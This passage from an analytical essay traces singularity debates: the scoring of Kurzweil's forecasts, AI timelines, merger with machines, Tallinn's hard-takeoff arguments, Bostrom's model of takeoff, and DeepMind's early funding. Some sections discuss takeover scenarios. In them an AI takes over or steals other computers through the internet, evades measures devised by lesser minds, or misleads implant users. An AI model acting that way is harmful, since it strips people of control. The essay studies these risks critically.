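| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

Kurzweil scored his own predictions far higher than either group of volunteers did, even without counting those that were running late. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he rated 12 predictions "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a couple of years. One was a supercomputer he had predicted for 2009, which was due to start work in 2012. Without those 12, he still had 115 out of 147, or 78 per cent.

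Most of the gap comes from how he read the predictions. He had written that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct partly because people carried music players and phones in their pockets, citing a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets as one example. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he marked this essentially correct partly by counting each core of a multi-core chip as a computer. He thought the existence of displays that project images onto the eye was enough to satisfy his prediction about them.

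Some of these readings are fair. A prediction that a technology will be common can be right even if the technology is not universal, and volunteers may not have known about every product. Armstrong had also recruited them partly on Less Wrong, a site closer to Yudkowsky than to Kurzweil. But a reader in 1999 would not have taken "embedded in clothing" to mean a phone in a pocket.

The score also depends on how one counts predictions. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil had earlier found 108 predictions in the same book and scored 102 as correct or essentially correct. Readers of Armstrong's post pointed out that many predictions depend on one another, so one mistake can count once or several times. Others were hardly predictions. One volunteer had marked Kurzweil wrong for claiming that intelligent roads would be in use, and right for claiming that local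 roads would still be mostly conventional.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance, since many of the predictions were specific and ambitious. Nobody had scored other forecasters of 1999 in the same way, so it is hard to say how good the result is, but 30 per cent is clearly too low for a method that is supposed to give fairly precise dates.

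The predictions were also less accurate over the longer period, although computing kept getting cheaper. The volunteers who judged them all agreed that five of the predictions for 2019 were false, each concerning virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays at the eye. The prediction they thought most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

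Some readers suggested that Kurzweil was right about what would happen but too early, since many of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. If he was a decade early, his human-level AI of 2029 would arrive in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he thought, it would arrive in 2059. Armstrong did not expect the errors to follow such a regular pattern. Another reader thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software, such as speech recognition and translation. That is only one person's impression, but it is some evidence against applying a uniform delay to a forecast about AI.

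### How Kurzweil got to 2029

In 2001 Kurzweil fitted a formula to his data for the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy in the year Y:

10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

The date at which this curve reaches the human brain depends on the estimate for the brain and also on the price. Hans Moravec's estimates for the brain were a hundred to a thousand times lower, because he thought that cleverer programs could do the same work with less computing. J. Storrs Hall questioned the price. Hall (2006), in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, pointed out that a company would happily pay a million dollars for a machine that makes good decisions. Kurzweil's formula gives these dates for the necessary hardware:

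| Calculations per second needed | Machine for $1,000 | Machine for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Moravec's lowest) | 2013 | 2002 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, to reproduce what each brain region does) | 2023 | 2013 |
| 10¹⁹ (Kurzweil, to simulate every neuron) | 2032 | 2023 |

The dates span thirty years, though all come from one curve. Even adjacent rows differ by about a decade, which is a long time for a forecast that names a single year.

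None of the dates is 2029. By then, on the same formula, $1,000 buys about 120 times the computing power Kurzweil estimated for the brain, and nothing distinguishes that year on the curve. He reached 2029 by adding six years to 2023 to allow for software. He left out this step in his remarks on the web page, where he said he had used the price data in 1999 to predict human-level AI by 2029.

He expected software to keep pace, telling Fortune, "Both hardware and software are progressing exponentially" (O'Keefe 2013, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*). But an exponential trend can date human-level AI only if we can measure what is growing and know how much of it is needed, and he had no such measure for understanding the brain.

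Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen raised this objection. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that the software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. He thought scientists were unlikely to reach that detailed understanding by 2045, because science would have to speed up enormously.

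Allen may be right about brain science, but that matters less than he and Kurzweil thought, because training on data is much closer to building AI from scratch than to copying the brain. Kurzweil deserves some credit, since training today's systems required the cheap computing he predicted. Still, if human-level AI arrives in 2029, that will support his date more than his argument for it.

### Forecasts made in 2026

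Forecasters still disagree by decades, largely because they mean different things by human-level AI. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second has harder criteria, including passing a long Turing test with images and sound as well as text, and assembling a model car. Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 falls between the two dates.

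Ray Kurzweil's own test is in some ways easier than the stricter Metaculus question. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor explained in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that the judges would communicate with the machine only by text, though it would have to communicate at least as competently as a person.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much higher standard in its June 2026 report "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", which covered AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that such AI exists before 2100, and gave 2050 as the median year if it does. Together these imply a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050. This forecast is compatible with expecting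 a machine to win Kurzweil's bet in 2029, because a machine that converses like a person may still be bad at advising surgeons or arguing cases in court.

Some forecasters now extrapolate AI capabilities instead of the cost of computing. In "Q1 2026 Timelines Update", Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. For the horizon to grow from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, or 28 to 31 months at that pace. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it takes about four years.

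This avoids Kurzweil's separate step from hardware to software, because performance on the measured tasks already depends on both. But someone must decide which time horizon counts as human-level, as Kurzweil had to decide how much computing power equals a brain. Success on tasks with clear answers also may not carry over to the rest of a job.

### Why the other school gave no dates

Yudkowsky rejected Moore's Law as a way to predict when human-level AI will arrive, and his own argument provided no other way. His argument covers what follows once a machine is good enough at improving itself, but the arrival date depends on when somebody finds the necessary ideas. A researcher who does not know how many ideas are missing cannot predict that date from the number already found.

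Hall accepted that breakthroughs are hard to predict but thought it just as mistaken not to predict them. As an example, he said that most scientists still considered powered flight impossible between 1903 and 1907, after the Wright brothers had flown. The example is a reason to avoid confident scepticism, but it does not help predict when human-level AI will arrive.

Vinge took a middle course by giving a range instead of a single year. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) kept his old range of 2005 to 2030, but allowed that a catastrophe might prevent the Singularity. He thought one of the strongest arguments for expecting it was that so many different lines of research might lead there, an argument that can hold even if each line is hard to date.

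Refusing to name a year is reasonable when nobody knows enough to choose one, but it makes a theory harder to test. Armstrong could score Kurzweil's predictions because Kurzweil had published dates, and Armstrong called that track record "something even better than credentials". Volunteers could not have marked the Institute's central claim true or false in 2009 or 2019. Neither a slow decade for AI nor a fast one in which people still did the research would have counted against it.

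The Institute could have reduced this problem by giving probabilities, such as a 10 per cent chance by one year and a 50 per cent chance by another. These numbers would express great uncertainty, but others could still check them against events, especially if the Institute made many such forecasts. The theory also makes claims about pace that do not need a date, such as that progress will keep accelerating once machines do the research. People could not test those claims while machines did little of the research.

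Predictions with dates can also be hard to test. In a film based on his 2005 book, Kurzweil had a computer character fail the Turing test in 2029 and pass it in 2033. He agreed that Kapor would win their bet in that case, but argued that his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because his critics expected such a machine to take centuries if it came at all. That is a fair answer to those critics, but a poor defence of the claim that smooth curves give fairly precise dates. Kurzweil did not say how late the machine would have to be for him to give up that claim.

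## Would merging with machines protect people?

If Kurzweil was right about people merging with machines, the date of human-level AI would matter much less, because people would grow more capable along with the machines. In *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril*, the text of a July 2005 lecture, Kurzweil (2006) asked what could protect people from a hostile machine more intelligent than they are.

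He reached the question through a series of threats and defences. A terrorist might engineer a deadly virus, but tiny robots in the blood could destroy it. If someone released destructive robots of this kind, AI could design a defence. Each defence has to be more intelligent than the threat, so this approach fails when the threat is the most intelligent thing there is. Kurzweil answered that AI would not be "an alien invasion". It would emerge from human civilisation, run inside people's bodies and brains, and in the end "be us". He therefore thought the best protection was a society with good values, such as openness and democracy, though he admitted that this was not foolproof.

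Kurzweil did not set this out as a formal argument, but it depends on three premises:

1. Enhancement keeps pace with AI, so that merged people are about as capable as any machine that has not merged with a person.
2. Merged people keep their values, including their concern for people who stay as they are.
3. Merged people can hold unmerged AI in check if it turns against them.

Merging would protect people only if those who merge keep up with the machines, still care about others, and can defend as easily as a machine can attack. People who fall behind cannot defend anyone, and people who keep up but stop caring about others become a danger themselves. Even able and well-meaning people may fail if attack is easier than defense.

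### Why Kurzweil opposed giving up the technology

People could also avoid the danger by not building such machines. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had called for "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous lines of research. Kurzweil replied that the dangerous technologies are the same ones that bring the benefits, so only a totalitarian government could suppress them. He argued that under a ban the work would continue in secret and become less stable, and responsible scientists could not easily get the knowledge they need to build defences. He said much the same at a meeting of AI researchers a year later, according to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*.

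He took the defence against computer viruses as his model of a good defence. Nobody licenses programmers or certifies their products, yet defenders usually respond to a new virus within hours or days. Viruses had done billions of dollars of damage, but nobody had taken the internet down for even a few seconds. The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because defenders can lose to a virus many times and still recover. Yudkowsky and Soares later argued that people would not get a second chance with a superintelligence.

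Whether a ban would drive research underground depends on how easy the research is to hide. Kurzweil pointed out that a college laboratory has all the tools for engineering a pathogen, whereas the materials for an atomic bomb are hard to get. The most capable AI systems are now closer to the bomb, since companies train them in enormous data centres. A hidden project would struggle to keep up, at least until better algorithms reduced the computing it needed. Kurzweil's objection is therefore stronger against a permanent ban than against licensing or a temporary slowdown. If a ban is hopeless, people have reason to look for other protection, but merger would not necessarily provide it.

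Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought Kurzweil had passed over regulation too quickly. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), he praised much of the book but was puzzled that its section on dangers described disasters from genetic engineering and nanobots and none from AI. Kurzweil wanted AI to be developed in an open free market, which he thought was the best way to build human values into it. Hibbard doubted that Kurzweil would have left nuclear weapons to an open market. The same month, Kurzweil and Joy had argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, so Kurzweil did accept restrictions on some dangerous knowledge.

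Hibbard also disputed Kurzweil's claim that no purely technical strategy could work. Kurzweil argued that a greater intelligence would always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. Hibbard replied that it would not look for a way around them if its designers had built it not to want one, which is close to the Institute's case for Friendly AI. He proposed using AIs that comply with regulations to find and eliminate those that do not, which would check hostile AI without requiring anyone to merge. His plan depends on whether designers can give an AI the right goals, a problem he called very difficult but necessary to solve.

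### Tallinn's three arguments for a hard takeoff

In April 2011 Jaan Tallinn, the Skype developer who spoke at the Summit the following year, took part in a London discussion of a documentary about Kurzweil in which people repeatedly raised the idea of merger. In his slides, Tallinn compared AI to an intercity train coming at several hundred kilometres an hour and asked whether anyone could hitch a lift on it. In an account of the talk in *Future technology*, the futurist David Wood (2011) explained the objection that people can merge with AI only if its algorithms improve slowly enough for them to stay in charge, so merger presupposes a soft takeoff. Tallinn gave three reasons to expect a hard takeoff.

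Tallinn began with a common criticism of Kurzweil, that exponential curves cannot continue forever. He thought the danger would arise once computers became better than people at writing software, regardless of the curve technology had followed to get there.

This is a good reply to the critics, but it does not show that the takeoff would be a hard one. "Better at writing software" covers many skills, and machines may acquire them years apart. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, and research there seems to have sped up, but not at a runaway pace. Writing a program someone has described is easier than deciding which program would make the next AI more intelligent. People may therefore pass Tallinn's point gradually, with some warning.

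He next argued that the right algorithm can matter as much as better hardware and can arrive unexpectedly. In 1993 Andrew Wiles surprised mathematicians by announcing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which they had failed to prove for centuries. Another researcher might find a crucial AI algorithm just as unexpectedly.

Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was less sudden than it looks. He had worked on it for about seven years, almost entirely in secret, and reviewers then found a gap that he and a former student closed the following year. His work does show that one person can get far ahead without anyone noticing. But Wiles needed little more than pen and paper, whereas an AI researcher usually has to train a large system to test an idea. An unexpected breakthrough is still possible, and it would be most dangerous if it needed very little computing.

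Tallinn's last argument was that computers keep improving while researchers look for the right algorithm, so the first AI may run on a machine several orders of magnitude faster than it needs. It could also take over other computers through the internet. Wood imagined the worst existing malware in the hands of an author a hundred times as clever.

A commenter on Wood's post said that Kurzweil had already allowed for this "hardware overhang". He had, but that supports Tallinn's argument. Kurzweil expected computers to be powerful enough several years before the software was ready, so his smooth curve leads to a large surplus of computing power when human-level AI arrives.

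In a comment on *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, a reader raised a better objection. If there is a surplus of useful resources, somewhat weaker AIs should already have used it, so anyone who expects a jump must explain why the ability to use it appears all at once. Perhaps the right algorithm does not work at all until somebody gets it exactly right, but then the jump comes from the algorithm, not the surplus. The reader also accepted that a new AI might earn or steal more computers, but thought this would help a few people in a basement much more than a government project that already had plenty.

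Tallinn's hardware argument therefore depends on his argument about sudden discoveries. So far, developers have tended to train larger models as better chips became available, which leaves less surplus computing power for the first human-level system. Some surplus would remain, because the computers used for months to train a model can then run many copies of it. That could suddenly increase the number of AI workers, though not necessarily their ability.

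None of the three arguments makes a hard takeoff certain, and Wood did not claim otherwise. He wrote that even a 5 per cent chance of one within twenty years would deserve serious thought, since nobody would board an aircraft with a 5 per cent chance of crashing. That is a reasonable standard for a plan meant to keep people safe, so if merger works only in a soft takeoff, people need another plan for a hard one.

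### Vinge's case for strengthening human minds

Vinge, who was more sympathetic to enhancement, had already reached a similar conclusion. In his talk at the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005, he cited Kurzweil and Moravec as reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which he said might begin without obvious warning and last less than 100 hours. It might start with an innocent experiment, a marketing success or the climax of an arms race. He compared it to an avalanche or an earthquake and said it might be beyond any rational planning.

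Vinge therefore wanted people to try for a soft takeoff, and thought intelligence amplification was the best way to do it. Thousands of researchers were already working on amplification, many of whom never thought about the Singularity. It might let people keep up with events as a runaway approached. He admitted that this might not slow the transition, but thought it could give people some chance to consider what was happening and influence it. With the internet, very large numbers of people could help watch over the process.

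This claim is more modest than Kurzweil's. Vinge's enhanced researchers need to understand AI only long enough to guide the transition, whereas Kurzweil's merged people have to remain as capable as AI afterwards.

Vinge also returned to his 1993 worry about the deadly competitiveness that evolution has left in people. His friend Mike Gannis called it "millions of years of bloody baggage" and said he would trust only himself to become a god first. Vinge agreed with Gannis's distrust of everyone else, but did not trust Gannis either. He thought governments could not be stopped from doing secret military research on amplification, so he wanted to encourage public research and have as many people as possible benefit from it. He thought humanity as a whole was already wiser than any one person.

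If Gannis is right, merged people could keep their values perfectly and still be dangerous, because those values would include rivalry and the wish to dominate as well as kindness. Spreading the technology widely would make it harder for one person or group to dominate, but it would also give more people the power to do great harm.

### Brain implants in 2025 and 2026

Kurzweil expected the basic tools for merger to arrive before human-level AI. The nearest existing technology is the brain–computer interface, which records brain signals and turns them into commands for a computer. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the brain region that controls movement.

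Few people have a Neuralink brain implant. In January 2025 three people had one, and the company planned 20 to 30 more that year, according to Fortune's *Musk says Neuralink implanted third patient with brain device* (2025). A year later the total was 21, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), so the company had slightly missed its target. By November 2026 more than 30 people had the implant, and the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental, as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

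Neuralink has said it wants to produce implants in high volume. A competitor's chief executive said in The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients as Elon Musk Continues Push* that this realistically meant hundreds to low thousands a year, and perhaps tens of thousands eventually. Even at 50,000 a year, implants would reach half a million people in ten years, or about one in 16,000 worldwide.

The speed of an implant is usually measured in bits per second, which is how much information the user conveys to the computer each second. In a 2017 Stanford study, three volunteers with earlier devices reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In October 2026, Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32 bits per second for controlling a cursor and said this was better than most able-bodied people can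 manage. ETV Bharat (2026) notes that nobody has independently checked that comparison.

The rise from 3.7 to 11.32 is a threefold gain in nine years, or one doubling about every five and a half years. METR's time horizon for AI systems has doubled every few months. The comparison is rough, because the two figures measure different things and the implant tests were not identical. But the difference in pace is about tenfold or more, which is hard to attribute to the choice of test. People could fall behind even in a ten-year takeoff, because keeping up depends on how fast enhancement improves compared with AI.

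Two developments suggest that progress may speed up. Paradromics, another implant maker, reports over 200 bits per second in its own benchmark, about 18 times Neuralink's record. But the benchmark measures how much information the hardware can transfer, not how quickly a patient can operate a computer. AI is also improving the implants. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, and some users now spend ten minutes a week recalibrating their device instead of ten minutes a day. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, considers such everyday reliability a more important stage than showing that implants work at all.

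But much of the remaining work cannot speed up in the same way. Surgeons have to operate on each patient, and operate again to replace the electrodes, whereas a developer can replace an AI model overnight. Researchers running a clinical trial also have to wait to see whether anything goes wrong. In Neuralink's first patient, some of the electrode threads pulled out of the brain. The company says that signals were better in 18 of the next 20 patients, and that no device had caused a serious medical problem.

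These devices also mainly help people with disabilities, whereas Kurzweil's argument requires devices that enhance healthy people. An able-bodied person averages 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, by Neuralink's figures. Neuralink's patients have typed up to 40 words a minute. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reported that a paralysed man with another implant typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6 per cent of them wrong. This is an enormous gain for someone who cannot move or speak, but a healthy person would gain little, since using their hands works about as well and needs no surgery.

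Bostrom, who had spoken at the first Summit, made this point more generally in his 2014 book, where he doubted that brain–computer interfaces would lead to superintelligence. Implants carry medical risks such as infection and bleeding. Severely disabled patients may accept these risks, but healthy people probably would not, especially since devices outside the body can provide most of the same benefits. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, but people are limited by how fast they can make sense of information. To speed that up, engineers would have to improve almost the whole brain. That would amount to building an AI, which would work just as well outside the skull.

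His argument allows for useful enhancement, since an implant that improved memory or concentration might help a great deal without speeding up every part of the brain. But Neuralink's results so far fit his view, because the company has made it easier for people to send commands without making them think any faster.

Neuralink plans to explore implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once it has shown consistent safety, according to Contrary Research, which writes reports for investors. In *The Merge*, Vance describes merger as a familiar idea in Silicon Valley and says that Musk expects it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merge was probably the best case for humanity. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which announced its plans in January 2026. It aims to join biological and artificial intelligence, and hopes to communicate with neurons using molecules and ultrasound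 instead of electrodes placed among them. That might remove some of Bostrom's medical objections, but it would not help the brain understand what it received any faster.

### Whether a better connection would keep people safe

Even if engineers solve these problems and connect brains to computers quickly and safely, people would still have to keep their values. A prototype that Neuralink showed in October 2026 illustrates the difficulty. NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación* (2026) explains that the user thinks of saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, which activates Grok, the AI agent from Musk's company xAI. Grok then carries out the task on a computer. CHIP Polska's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) adds that only one person has tried the prototype and that Neuralink has published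 no detailed figures on its reliability.

In this arrangement the user makes the request and the AI does most of the thinking. A faster link would help the user give better instructions and notice mistakes sooner. But it would not change the goals the AI learned in training, and an AI that would mislead a user at a keyboard could also mislead one with an implant.

Kurzweil expected a much closer union. In his 2024 book, in a passage quoted by Human Life Review, he predicted that people would expand their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud". Part of a person's mind would then run on computers that someone else owns. In his 2005 lecture, he mentioned an implant for Parkinson's disease that can receive new software from outside the patient. He offered it as evidence that his forecasts were realistic, but it also shows how an outsider might change what a brain does. He expected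 that governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor the software running in people's brains.

The best argument for merging is that it might avoid having to specify human values. Yudkowsky thought nobody could reduce what people care about to a short instruction, but a living brain already contains those values. If engineers added to that brain a little at a time, the person could try each addition and reject any that felt wrong. This is an advantage over building a mind from nothing. But the person's judgment becomes less reliable as the additions take over more of the thinking, because earlier additions have shaped the mind that judges each new one. Someone whose values had drifted might sincerely report that nothing was wrong.

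Even if values stayed stable after merging, it would remain unclear whose values they were. When Kurzweil wrote that AI would reflect our values "because it will be us", Hibbard asked, "But which of us?" He expected the wealthy and powerful to merge first, and others to follow later if they were allowed to. Without regulation, he thought, the gaps in intelligence between people could grow larger than the gap between people and their pets today, and the most intelligent might have correspondingly little respect for everyone else. People who had not merged would then depend on the goodwill of those who had, much as everyone would depend on the goodwill of a superintelligent machine.

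People who merge with machines may also be too slow to hold hostile AI in check, because part of their thinking would still run on neurons. Salamon (2011) wrote that biological minds run at a fixed rate, while software can move to faster hardware as soon as someone builds it. If one per cent of the thinking behind a decision has to take place in neurons, the whole person can think at most a hundred times as fast as before, however fast the machine part becomes. An AI with no biological part would not have this limit.

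Merged people could remove the limit by leaving nearly everything to the machine part. But their safety would then depend on whether that part had goals they could accept, which is the problem Friendly AI was meant to solve. If engineers could solve it for a machine attached to a brain, they could probably solve it for a standalone one, and people could use that machine for protection without merging.

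Merged people might still win if they had an advantage other than speed, such as control of most of the world's computers or trustworthy AIs working for them. But neither advantage requires an implant, since governments or companies could arrange both with people who type their orders.

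## What the split changed in later thinking about AI risk

Kurzweil was optimistic about machines more intelligent than people mainly because he expected people to merge with them. The writers who brought the subject into universities after 2010 gave merger little weight as a safety plan, and they rebuilt Good's argument for an intelligence explosion without Kurzweil's curves of accelerating progress. That suggests the split between the schools shaped the study of AI risk. The history of the people and the money supports this less well. Three years after Yudkowsky explained how the camps differed, the conference they shared helped DeepMind, one of the first companies founded to build human-level AI, get funding.

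### Good's argument without the curves

David Chalmers kept the word "singularity" but narrowed it. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) reserved it for the intelligence explosion that Good had described, "whether or not this intelligence explosion goes along with a speed explosion". In a speed explosion, faster machines design still faster ones at ever shorter intervals. His own argument has three steps:

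1. People will build AI at the human level.
2. Human-level AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any person.
3. That AI will lead to superintelligence, at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, provided that no defeater, such as a war or a decision not to build such machines, intervened. After 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers (2012) was just as cautious, concluding that there will be superintelligence "within centuries" unless a defeater occurs. His argument does not rely on price curves. He thought the main obstacle was software, and hardware trends cannot show when that obstacle will be overcome.

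Chalmers recognised that diminishing returns could stop the explosion, as in Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle", but he took more seriously the possibility that people or machines would choose not to continue.

Muehlhauser and Salamon, in the Institute's "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), were more eager to avoid the word "singularity," explaining that people associated it with several claims they did not intend to defend. They argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that there was a good chance an intelligence explosion would follow, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value. They treated better hardware as one of several things that might speed up AI, along with better algorithms and larger datasets.

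They also defined intelligence by how efficiently a system achieves its goals across many environments. A machine could meet that definition without being conscious or resembling a brain, so two common objections to Kurzweil do not apply to it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had raised a different objection, that some mathematical problems probably stay hard for any computer. They agreed but did not think this made an intelligence explosion less plausible.

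Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to its largest audience. He gave up the word in his first chapter, complaining that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". In its place he used an equation for the rate at which a system's intelligence, I, grows:

dI/dt = O/R

O is optimisation power, the amount of skilled effort applied to improving the system. R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. The result depends on where the effort comes from and on how R changes.

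| Source of the effort | Recalcitrance | Growth of I |
|---|---|---|
| People, at a constant level | Constant | Straight line |
| The system, in proportion to I | Rises in proportion to I | Straight line |
| The system, in proportion to I | Constant | Exponential |
| The system, in proportion to I | Falls as 1/I | Infinite at a definite date |

Kurzweil's smooth curve and Yudkowsky's runaway are thus both solutions of one equation, and the dispute between them becomes a question about R. Nobody had measured it. Bostrom argued that it would probably be low near the human level and judged a takeoff lasting decades improbable. The philosopher David Thorstad later objected that many of Bostrom's examples describe what a rapid improvement would look like without giving evidence that one will happen. (Thorstad calls Good's thesis "the singularity hypothesis", so the label survived in philosophy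 even after Bostrom discarded it.)

### What the new version left out

At first, writers on AI risk still discussed human enhancement. Chalmers devoted the last part of his paper to the place of people in a world with superintelligence. He listed four possibilities, which were extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He preferred integration, and thought it would eventually require people to upload their minds to computers. Bostrom discussed embryo selection in detail and estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos might add about 11 IQ points. But he expected machines to overtake enhanced humans, so he concentrated his safety plans on the machines.

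Later writers on AI risk largely dropped Vinge's proposal to enhance people so that they could supervise the transition. Yudkowsky has since returned to something like it, arguing that people should halt work on superintelligence and use the time to make humans more intelligent.

Gradual change also received less attention. Much of Bostrom's book concerns a single project with a large enough lead to dominate the world. That focus draws attention to what the project's designers must get right beforehand, and away from how courts, employers or armies might adapt over ten years. Christiano's 2018 case for a gradual takeoff brought some attention back to gradual change.

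In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) returned to the broader subject of rapid technological change and treated an AI takeover as one of many challenges it would bring. They expected about a century's worth of progress in a decade once AI could replace human researchers, even without a software feedback loop and even if computing power stopped growing. This is close to the core claim of accelerating change. On Kurzweil's schedule, the rate of progress doubles every decade and reaches ten times its 2000 level in about 2033.

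It is unclear how much of this was due to the split. Bostrom had already separated the same three groupings in Hanson's 1998 discussion, so he did not need Yudkowsky's 2007 essay to tell the schools apart. He objected to the word "singularity" mainly because it had too many meanings and the wrong associations, which would have given an academic author reason to avoid it even if the two schools had agreed about everything.

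The split matters more for Muehlhauser and Salamon than for Chalmers. They worked for the Institute, which was one of the parties to the split, and they listed what they were not claiming. Their chapter is good evidence that the distinction shaped how the Institute presented itself to academics, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole. Chalmers was influenced more by the Summit, a platform the two schools shared. He wrote in his acknowledgements that an invitation to speak there in 2009 had spurred him to think further about the subject.

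### How DeepMind found its first investor

Demis Hassabis, a former games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, spoke at the Summit in August 2010 about how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of intellectual task at least as well as a person. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly because he wanted a minute with Thiel. DeepMind's first public appearance was the logo on his opening slide.

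His approach belonged to neither school. He thought researchers who tried to copy the brain's physical networks were working at the wrong level, an objection that applied to Kurzweil's preferred route. He wanted engineers to borrow the brain's general methods, such as learning by replaying experiences during sleep. He also presented no argument about runaway self-improvement.

Hassabis met Thiel at a party at Thiel's home, according to Business Insider, which cited a report in the *New York Times*. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and caught his interest by talking about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel agreed to see him the next day with his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Cade Metz had reported in the *Times* in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel.

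Hodson puts Thiel's investment at £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, or 70 per cent. Business Insider gives about $2.25 million, roughly the same sum at the exchange rate of the time. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn corrected some accounts that name him as an original backer. His fund joined only the later rounds and ended up with a stake of about 1 per cent.

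Here the conference the two schools shared mattered more than their split. If the Institute had held only small workshops for people who accepted its argument, Hassabis would have had no lecture to give. But the conference may not have been essential. Legg already knew the Institute's work, and his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence had won a $10,000 prize from its Canadian branch. Yudkowsky knew Thiel, so the founders might have reached Thiel through the Institute anyway. They might also have found another investor, though few people were willing to fund AGI in 2010.

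Thiel's motives did not fit neatly into either camp. He paid for much of the Institute's work on making AI safe, yet he had told the 2009 Summit that his greatest fear was that the Singularity would take too long, because he thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. Legg, who had warned Yudkowsky in 2008 that a group putting Friendliness first would probably not win the race, helped found a company that intended to be early in that race.

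Some of the Institute's concern carried over into Google's $600 million purchase of DeepMind in January 2014. An anonymous source told Hodson that a contract signed before the sale gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist. The purchase also put associates of both schools under one employer, because Kurzweil had joined Google in December 2012, the same month the Institute sold the Summit.

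OpenAI followed in 2015, partly because Altman and Musk did not want Google to reach AGI first. Both men had recommended Bostrom's book, and Thiel was among the announced backers. Altman later wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind get funded and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic of his company, so his claim that Yudkowsky did the most deserves little weight. But his remark about DeepMind agrees with Metz's report. The Institute began in 2000 as an effort to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and only later turned to the dangers. It probably helped to start the race to build AGI, even though it had come to fear such a race.

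### The argument that both schools are one ideology

Some critics think these connections show that the split was superficial. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argued this in "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics, noting that Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", also led the British Eugenics Society. They argue that the movements share members, donors and a vision of enhanced or digital people spreading through space, and that this vision drives the race to build AGI. In their view, people who promise a machine utopia and people who fear extinction both help to make AGI look like the only thing that matters.

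There is plenty of overlap. Kurzweil was on the Institute's board, at least nominally. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, whose 2004 conference the Institute sponsored. Thiel funded both the safety institute and DeepMind.

The science writer Adam Becker relied less on tracing where the ideas came from. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he criticised Kurzweil for extending exponential trends that must eventually stop, and Yudkowsky for treating intelligence as a single thing that a machine can increase without limit. He saw an "ideology of technological salvation" behind both views. It treats every problem as one that technology can solve, suits companies that depend on growth, and promises an escape from human limits, including death.

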